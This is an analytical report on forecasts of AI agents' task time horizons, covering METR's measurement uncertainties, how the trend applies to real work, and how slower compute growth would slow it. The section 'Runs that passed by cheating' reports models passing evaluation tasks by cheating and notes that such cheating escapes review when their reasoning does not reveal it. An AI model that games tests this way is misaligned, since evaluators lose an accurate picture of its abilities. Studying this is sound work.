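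| Spring 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute: 3–3.5 hours at 80% by end of 2026 | Medians of three groups | Perhaps 5–8 hours in September | Probably too low |

Forecasts that relied on the long-run trend were too low, while those from *AI 2027*, which assumed accelerating growth, were too high. The low forecasts were not independent failures, because they all gave too much weight to a doubling time of 5 to 7 months and the same few models exceeded them. Forecasters who respond by always predicting higher could make the opposite mistake, as Cotra may have done in March.

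Forecasts for other tests have also tended to be too low, but less strongly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people's predictions for five benchmarks. The median predictions were almost exactly right on two. They were too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems (62% against an actual 82%), and on OSWorld, which tests computer use (60% against 73%). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 81%).

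Cotra also made ten predictions about what AI would achieve in 2026, giving five an 80% chance and the other five a 20% chance. If those odds were right, about four of the first group and one of the second should come true by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra judged in August that AI had probably achieved three of the first group and arguably one of the second, which was to write a mathematics paper good enough for a top journal. Cotra estimated that progress was 30–50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and event organising roughly on track.

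### What a better test would fix in advance

A fair test of these forecasts needs a rule for changes of task suite. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* will switch to an updated suite if that suite is a clear successor and its tasks are about as difficult as the old ones at the same length. Someone still has to judge whether the difficulty is comparable. METR could reduce the need for judgement by running several older models on each new suite and publishing their horizons on both the old and new suites. At one point, traders' odds in the market implied a median doubling time of about 3.9 months, close to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November.

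The forecaster should also state the success rate, whether a model has to be released or measured before the deadline, and whether later corrections count. If the suite might saturate, it helps to ask for the probability that the horizon will pass each of several thresholds, as Jurkovic did. METR could confirm that Claude Mythos Preview had passed 16 hours even though it couldn't give an exact figure.

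The test also has to run long enough to distinguish the rival forecasts. After one year, doubling times of 7 and 4 months produce horizons that differ by a factor of 2.4. With doubling times of 4.3 and 3.6 months, the horizons differ by a factor of only 1.5, which is less than the uncertainty in any recent model's horizon. That gap takes almost two years to reach a factor of two, and superexponential growth may be just as hard to detect at first.

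## How uncertain are the measurements behind the trend?

A single model's estimated time horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but an error that affects every model equally moves projected dates by only a few months. Errors that mainly affect the newest models matter more, because they change the estimated growth rate. These errors are most likely on tasks that take people more than a working day, where METR has the least evidence.

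### Errors in the level and in the growth rate

If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but keeps its slope. The date at which it reaches a given target then shifts by:

shift = log₂ (error factor) × doubling time

ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in the human times, which is 1.2 doublings. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, this moves a projected date by about four months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly noted that, with a doubling time of 7 months, even a tenfold error would change the date by only about two years.

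| Error in every horizon | Doublings | Shift at 3.6 months | Shift at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 0.3 | 1 month | 2 months |
| 2.3× | 1.2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 10× | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |

An error in only the newest horizons would make the recent acceleration much less certain than the long-run trend. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon is 6 hours instead of the estimated 12, and all earlier horizons are right. Measured from GPT-2 in 2019, the doubling time lengthens only from 5.8 to 6.2 months, because one of 14 doublings is lost. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a year before Claude Opus 4.6, it lengthens from 3.2 to 4.4 months.

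METR considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than any one model's horizon. Its 95% intervals for a model's horizon have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more accurate than the individual estimates because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks, but METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

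### Human times for long tasks

Most of the human completion times for TH1.1's longest tasks are estimates. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if these estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

METR measured how noisy the human times are by comparing several people's times on the same task and by comparing estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's likely true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4.

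Even if these errors are random, they can bias the results for the strongest models. Many of the tasks with the longest listed times will be ones whose times were overestimated, just as the top scorers on an exam will include many who were lucky. Models that succeed on those tasks then get horizons that are too long.

METR tried two ways of correcting for this. In the first, it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. In the second, it added extra random errors to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times with no errors. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60% for frontier models.

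The second correction made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it would also slow the trend. The doubling time would lengthen from 4.5 to 4.9 months when measured from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, and from 3.2 to 3.9 months when measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times in the horizon estimates, the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%, but the doubling time barely changed. This fits METR's results, because even a large correction to the newest models' horizons is small compared with the growth since 2019 or 2023.

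Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, has the opposite effect, raising horizons by 28–47% according to ErnestScribbler. Applying both this increase and METR's correction for noise would put Claude Opus 4.6 at 10 to 11 hours, close to the published 12 hours. METR also estimates that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make the human times about 25% longer.

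### Runs that passed by cheating

METR's checks may miss some runs that passed by cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer found many cases of cheating by reading GPT-5's reasoning. This method works only when the model's reasoning reveals what it is doing.

The few cases of cheating that escape review could matter most on long tasks, because there are so few long tasks. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest how large the effect could be. It succeeded in 86–100% of its runs on four public RE-Bench tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 had managed 0–50%. When METR left out all the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks these successes were genuine, and Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the tasks. But undetected cheating on a handful of long tasks could have raised the horizon by a similar amount.

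If all models cheated equally often, cheating would mostly shift the whole trend line rather than change its slope. If newer models cheat more often, or hide it better, the measured trend is too steep. Marking every cheating run as a failure can make a model look weaker than it is, since it might have solved the task without cheating.

### The shape of the success curve

METR's horizons also depend on the curve it fits to the results. The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 was a penalty on steep curves, which made every model's success rate appear to fall too slowly as tasks got longer. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, so the data mainly determine the upper part of its curve. A curve that falls too slowly from there reaches 50% at too long a task length, which overstates the model's horizon. The correction lowers recent models' horizons by at most 20% and delays a projected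 date by about a month at the current pace.

Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. If a steep curve predicts 99.9% success on short tasks and the model achieves only 90%, the fitting procedure makes the whole curve shallower. To test this, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

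METR then tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to task length. The next table shows how these and METR's other checks affect the results for recent models.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | Lower for most recent models |
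| Correcting for noise in human times | About 30% lower (0–60%) | About 20% higher (0–50%) |
| Capping tasks at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Little change |

Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon. Using only private tasks and correcting for noise lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, at the lower end of its published interval. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

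### Converting human time into difficulty for AI

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 AI systems. They began with a simplified version of METR's formula:

logit p = a − b log₂ t

Each system has its own ability a, but all systems share one slope b. METR had already found that this version predicted unseen results better than the other curves it tried. With only 228 tasks, estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information.

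Nguyen and Fithian then replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve f:

logit p = a − b f(log₂ t)

The curve f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI, and is the same for all 26 systems. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and it can rise but never fall. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line.

Their most detailed model uses item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty together. Here the AI systems are the pupils and the tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty is f of its length, plus one adjustment for its task family and another for the task itself, so two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

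This model also allows for the tendency of a system's repeated runs on the same task to have the same outcome. In 83% of cases, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The shared-slope formula would predict only about 60% if the runs were independent.

The researchers compared the methods by cross-validation. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each method to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. They kept each family within one group so that no method was fitted to a near-copy of a task it had to predict. They scored the predictions in four ways and weighted the tasks in three ways, which gave 12 comparisons. Both of their models did better than the shared-slope formula in all 12.

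Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The curves for the strongest systems nearly coincide, so the new methods change the latest horizons far less than the GPT-4-era ones, some of which move outside METR's 95% intervals.

The cause is the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty rises by 0.2 units with each doubling of task length in this stretch and by 1 unit elsewhere, a system that gains about 0.8 units of ability would go from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, a 15-fold increase. From a 30-minute horizon, the same gain would produce only a 1.7-fold increase, to about 52 minutes.

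Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line assumption seems to average out the flat stretch, so its graph is a better record of ability than of time horizons in the strict sense. This weakens the concern that the flat stretch made growth in 2023 and 2024 look too fast.

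They do not challenge the exponential growth. None of their methods uses release dates, so the trend appears only when they plot the results against time. They also assume that the human times are accurate and that the tasks are representative. No TH1.1 task is longer than 30 hours, and they warn that beyond that length, difficulty could rise slowly or steeply.

### Reliability above 50%

A model can have a long 50% horizon without being reliable on long tasks. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 long software tasks at least once, but only four of them reliably.

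Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to calculate horizons at higher success rates. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon. An agent with a one-hour half-life has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, 25% for a two-hour task and 6% for a four-hour task. Ord attributes this decline to long tasks having more steps and agents being bad at recovering from a failed step.

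Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Each further "nine" of reliability divides the horizon by ten. The table applies these ratios to an agent with a 40-hour horizon, like GPT-6 Astra's, and compares the results with METR's curve, using the slope b = 0.6 from the earlier example. The last column shows how long after the 50% horizon each stricter horizon would reach a given length, if all of them double every 3.6 months.

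| Success rate | Horizon with Ord's formula | Horizon with METR's curve | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours | 6–8 months |
| 90% | 6 hours | 3 hours | 10–13 months |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 12 minutes | 22–28 months |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 49 seconds | 34–41 months |

The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than Ord's formula predicts. The formula puts the 80% horizon at a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter (15 minutes against 59), a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. But the ratio is usually between a quarter and a sixth, and METR's figures imply only about a tenth for Claude Opus 4.6 (70 minutes against 12 hours).

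Differences between tasks could explain part of this. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is then 3 hours, 4.5 times its 80% horizon of 40 minutes, although Ord's formula holds exactly for each group. The high share of tasks on which every run has the same result also suggests that failure depends more on the task than on bad luck during a run.

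After METR corrects for noise in the human task times, Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a sixth of its 50% horizon. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. METR's alternative curves mostly make these horizons longer. The 80% horizons are therefore much less certain than their use as a second trend line suggests, although even a tenfold error in all of them would move a forecast date by only about a year.

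METR estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths to measure 99% horizons, which is more than its whole suite contains. It would also need far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

People's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer than Ord's formula predicts. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6%, which does not follow from the formula.) People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the average may combine people with very different skills.

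*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that the human-relative horizon, the task length up to which AI does better than people, doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

That measure is extremely sensitive to how well people do on the tasks. In *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 would fall to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The same change moved the projected date when AI matches people at every task length only from early to late 2026.

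## Does the trend hold for real work?

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program usually checks whether an agent has succeeded. Most paid work is harder to score, and AI may be improving at it more slowly. If so, the time-horizon trend is accurate for the tests but unreliable for predicting when AI could do a particular job.

One reason to expect this is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each attempt. Epoch AI notes that labs have deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, the fields where Epoch found acceleration. Progress did not speed up on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, which gives models no external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has largely neglected. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily go undetected.

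If AI is worse at ordinary work than at the tasks used to measure the trend, but improves at both equally fast, forecasts based on the trend are too early by a fixed number of months. If AI also improves more slowly at ordinary work, the error grows every year.

### Messier tasks and other domains

Kwa and colleagues looked for such a lag in their 2025 paper. They scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work "messy", such as unstated success criteria. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

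Agents did worse on messy tasks than task length alone would predict. Each extra feature that made a task messy lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But agents improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

On the example curve used earlier (b = 0.6), losing 8 percentage points of success rate near the 50% mark is like making the task 1.5 times as long. Six extra messiness features, roughly the difference between METR's average task and the least messy research paper, would cut the horizon to about a ninth of its length. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is a delay of just under a year. METR had no tasks as messy as a research paper, so this calculation goes beyond the evidence.

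In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across nine other benchmarks, including tests of scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Most horizons were growing about as fast as those for software, although self-driving improved more slowly. The horizons varied widely in length, and those for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks.

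This is good evidence that the trend extends beyond METR's own tasks, but weaker evidence that it holds for ordinary jobs, because most of these benchmarks also have answers that a program can check. When METR released TH1.1, it acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and that the new suite probably measured a slightly different trend.

### When people judge the results

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified counts a code change as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. METR asked maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, to review changes that AI agents had written for this benchmark. The maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, either for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions (summarised in *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows*, 2026).

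Maintainers also reject some changes written by people, but METR still found a rejection rate of about half after allowing for this. Unlike human contributors, who can normally revise their work after a review, the agents had no chance to do so. The study shows that test scores overstate how much AI code is ready to use, but it does not show that agents cannot write acceptable code.

An earlier METR study had a similar result. In August 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge. METR therefore warns that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

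Rejections can shorten a time horizon by more than they might seem to. Suppose maintainers accept a fixed share of the changes that pass the tests, whatever the length of the task:

chance of acceptance = chance of passing the tests × share accepted

If they accept 80% of the work that passes the tests, the agent needs a 62.5% chance of passing to have a 50% chance of acceptance. On the example curve, its 50% horizon is then 1.8 times shorter. If they accept 60%, the horizon is 6.4 times shorter. If they accept only half, the agent has no 50% horizon, because even if it always passed the tests, its work would be accepted only half the time. It could then gain one only if the share accepted rose, and automated tests don't measure that share.

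Kinniment and colleagues chose judgement tasks relevant to automating AI research for METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rated designs by models from a year ago as "clearly below the bar" and those by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". A design that narrowly clears this bar can apparently still be of no use to METR's staff. These two ratings can't be used to calculate a doubling time to compare with the one for software. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

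Epoch AI has run a broader test, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch gave models tasks that its employees do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the standards expected of a person. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each averaging 65% of the available marks. Since a task can earn part marks, this doesn't mean 65% of the work was good enough to use. In a smaller test in February, one Epoch researcher had found that AI failed all the tasks he tried to hand over.

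### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe real work directly because their researchers give agents thousands of tasks. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents complete these tasks without human help.

 The figures below are those reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

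| Estimated human time | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The first report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains how the company made its earlier estimates. An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI used the estimated time a person would need as a stand-in for difficulty. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably favours the agents because they do best on work with a clear outcome. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison.

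The length of task an agent can handle depends heavily on how much help it gets. Over the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two findings are compatible, because an intern works under direction.

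Success also depends heavily on the type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The average success rate can therefore rise because researchers change what they delegate. If they delegated only these two types of task, increasing the share of monitoring tasks from zero to 39% would raise the average from 25% to 46%, even if the agents did not improve.

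Changes in what researchers delegate could also hide progress. OpenAI found that researchers were handing over more high-level work as they came to rely on agents, and this work may be harder than routine tasks of the same length. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. Researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

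Each month's two success rates give a rough time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. In October, the logit of the success rate was −0.16 at the shorter length and −0.62 at the longer one, so b is 0.46. The success rate reaches 50% about a third of a doubling below 2.8 hours, which puts October's time horizon at 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes.

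By this estimate, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks doubled every 5 months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's estimate. The horizons themselves differ much more than their growth rates. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's TH2 suite is about 40 hours, 18 times the October figure for OpenAI's internal tasks.

Google has started to publish similar data in Gemini 4 Argon's model card, the document that describes the model's abilities and limits. At 80% success, the ratios Naam calculates from the two companies' data imply a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 12 minutes at OpenAI.

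### Naam's critique

Naam argues that these data contradict both *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's trend. He blames how benchmarks select tasks, because automatically scored tests leave out most of the messiness of real work. His main comparison uses horizons at 80% success, inferred from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Horizon at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
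|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the ECI, for matching models | 33 | 41 |
| Inferred from the ECI, for the frontier on 1 September | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. He lists three objections to his argument: the ECI may be the wrong index, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

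The choice of index matters most for the largest ratios, because the ECI gives the frontier a much longer 80% horizon than the 5 to 8 hours inferred from GPT-6 Astra's result on TH2. Dividing 5 to 8 hours by OpenAI's 12 minutes gives a ratio of 25 to 40. The figure of 33 therefore holds without the ECI, provided that OpenAI's researchers were mostly using models about as strong as GPT-6 Astra, but the figure of 133 depends on the ECI.

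If Anthropic were ahead of other companies, that would not explain the ratios of 33 and 41 either, because they compare each company's internal results with benchmark estimates for matching models. Such a lead could explain part of the larger ratios, which use the best model from any company. Anthropic has not published comparable success rates. It estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, but a share of work can't be converted into a time horizon.

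Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for Naam's comparison. Researchers may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed, or give it instructions that nobody could follow. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them. The next table shows how much a fixed share of impossible tasks shortens the measured horizon of an agent that otherwise follows the example curve.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
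|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times shorter | 2.2 times shorter |
| 15% | 1.5 times shorter | 5 times shorter |
| 19% | 1.7 times shorter | 32 times shorter |
| 20% or more | At least 1.8 times shorter | Does not exist |

If 19% of the delegated tasks were impossible, that alone would produce almost all of the 33-fold gap at 80% success. The 18-fold gap at 50% success is more robust, because the same share of impossible tasks would account for only a factor of 1.7.

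Impossible tasks could also make progress look slower than it is. The table below repeats the calculation, first with OpenAI's published success rates and then assuming that 20% of tasks were impossible in both months. The success rates in the last two rows cover only the possible tasks.

| Assumption | Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks possible | 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
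| All tasks possible | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 20% impossible | 50% | 72 minutes | 4.1 hours | 3.9 months |
| 20% impossible | 80% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6.0 months |

The first two rows support Naam's claim that the gap is widening, especially at 80% success. But if 20% of tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon grows almost as fast as METR's. The 80% figures are fragile because they come from extending a line from tasks of 2 to 8 hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed 32% of the 4–8 hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would barely change.

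Even with a fifth of the tasks impossible, GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about ten times its horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks. The two sources may time different people, which could explain some of the gap. METR times newcomers to a project. On the five issues that Kwa and colleagues compared, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, its 2.2-hour tasks might take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours, which could close most or all of the gap.

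A forecaster interested in unaided work inside an AI company can project the internal horizon directly. It would reach a 40-hour working week in mid-2028 if it grows from 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubles every 5 months, or in late 2027 if it grows from 4.1 hours and doubles every 3.9 months. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours on METR's tasks in September 2026, so the internal horizon would be one to two years behind. Other occupations could be further behind, since AI research involves a lot of programming and its researchers are among the heaviest users of agents.

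## What would slower compute growth do to capability trends?

If developers' compute grew half as fast, time horizons would probably grow 20–50% more slowly. The size of the effect depends mostly on whether better algorithms also need growing compute. Data from the frontier labs can't yet test this estimate, because their compute was still growing several-fold a year in late 2026.

### Tying the time horizon to compute

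Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built the most explicit model of this link. Their first equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, A is the gain from algorithmic progress, and F is an unspecified function. Another equation describes how algorithms improve:

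rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Economists use the same equation for research in general, usually with researchers as the input instead of compute.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value, where the top and bottom grow equally fast. Algorithms then improve at a steady rate:

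growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If labs also divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, and the time horizon grows at this rate:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If γ, λ and β stay constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. These rates are logarithmic, so growth of 4× a year (two doublings) is twice as fast as growth of 2× (one doubling).

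The argument that γ is constant rests on OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons, which both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, ten times as much training compute would lengthen the horizon 2.8-fold without new algorithms, and algorithmic progress accounts for almost half of all horizon growth.

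The next table starts from a doubling time of 3.6 months with compute growing 4× a year, then lengthens the doubling time in proportion as compute growth slows. Growth of 2.5× a year matches recent chip sales, and 1.3× is roughly what constant spending would buy.

| Compute growth per year | Horizon doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 2.5× | 5.4 months | 18 months |
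| 2× | 7.2 months | 24 months |
| 1.3× | 19 months | 64 months |

### The evidence and the OpenAI projection

If the model is right, a family of AI models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, inferring most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. That share rose to 95% after they allowed for Llama's larger models having too little training data for their size.

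However, the line levels off slightly for the largest models, and a curve that bends downwards fits better, at 97%. The researchers do not consider the test decisive because it covers only two families and 30 data points.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, as The Information reported it in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% success it is seven years later than the simple trend implies. If returns to compute diminish as the bending curve suggests, even the one-week horizon arrives seven years later than the trend implies, instead of two.

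Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from 3.6 to 7.2 months, a milestone that was six months away is delayed by six months, and one that was two years away is delayed by two years.

The forecast for one-month tasks is out of date because it assumed a doubling time of about 7 months. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would reach a working month around mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The four-year delay would then disappear for this milestone, although longer horizons and stricter success rates could still be delayed.

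### How fast algorithms improve

In February 2026, Epoch AI surveyed estimates of algorithmic progress. Most use data on published models to measure how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. These include two studies by the survey's author, Anson Ho, and his colleagues. Whitfill and colleagues instead used their own equations to infer how fast algorithms must have improved to explain the growth in horizons.

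*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls, then removes the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each capability level, it finds the least training compute any model has used to reach that level and measures how fast that minimum falls over time.

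| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (main method) | 6× | 2–50× |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | 60× | |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while Epoch AI's best guess includes later stages such as reinforcement learning. MIRI's figure measures catching up to an existing capability. A developer can do this with little compute by distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output), but distillation does little to advance the frontier. The 60× figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast frontier models would improve without more compute.

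New algorithms alone can't easily explain even a 10× gain per year. At that rate, the gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be about a millionfold, yet Epoch AI notes that the two models' designs are not that different.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

The proportional model predicts a large slowdown because it assumes that algorithmic progress slows along with growth in training compute. The table below compares it with the opposite assumption, that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. In each row, the horizon initially doubles every 3.6 months while compute grows 4× a year, and compute growth then slows.

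| Algorithmic progress | Doubling time at 2× compute growth | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute | 7.2 months | 24 months | Lengthens without limit |
| Continues at 3.5× a year | 4.9 months | 17 months | 7.6 months |
| Continues at 10× a year | 4.4 months | 15 months | 5.8 months |

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that algorithmic progress needs compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they removed well-known innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and all of them together improved compute efficiency less than tenfold. An earlier estimate had put the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

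The researchers could explain most of the difference only by innovations that help more as training runs get larger. They extrapolate that efficiency rose 3,360-fold. The transformer contributed a factor of 352 and a better balance between model size and data a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. So a developer with no new ideas would still have become more efficient as its training runs grew, and slower compute growth would have slowed that improvement.

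This mechanism differs from the one in the proportional model, where compute helps researchers find new ideas, but it supports the same conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated the results to 10²³, which weakens their evidence. They also left out improvements in later training stages and did not run experiments on better data.

Better data may depend less on compute. Labs spend billions of dollars on it, and Epoch AI considers it the more likely explanation for gains in the year to February 2026, when training compute grew little. Labs can obtain some of this data with money and skilled staff, without larger training runs. But generating synthetic data takes compute, so slower compute growth would still have some effect.

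A lab could also soften a slowdown by moving compute from experiments to training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs made up about 10% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. With γ at 0.45, doubling OpenAI's share to 20% would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 1.4, equal to less than two months of growth at the current pace. It would also leave less compute for finding better algorithms.

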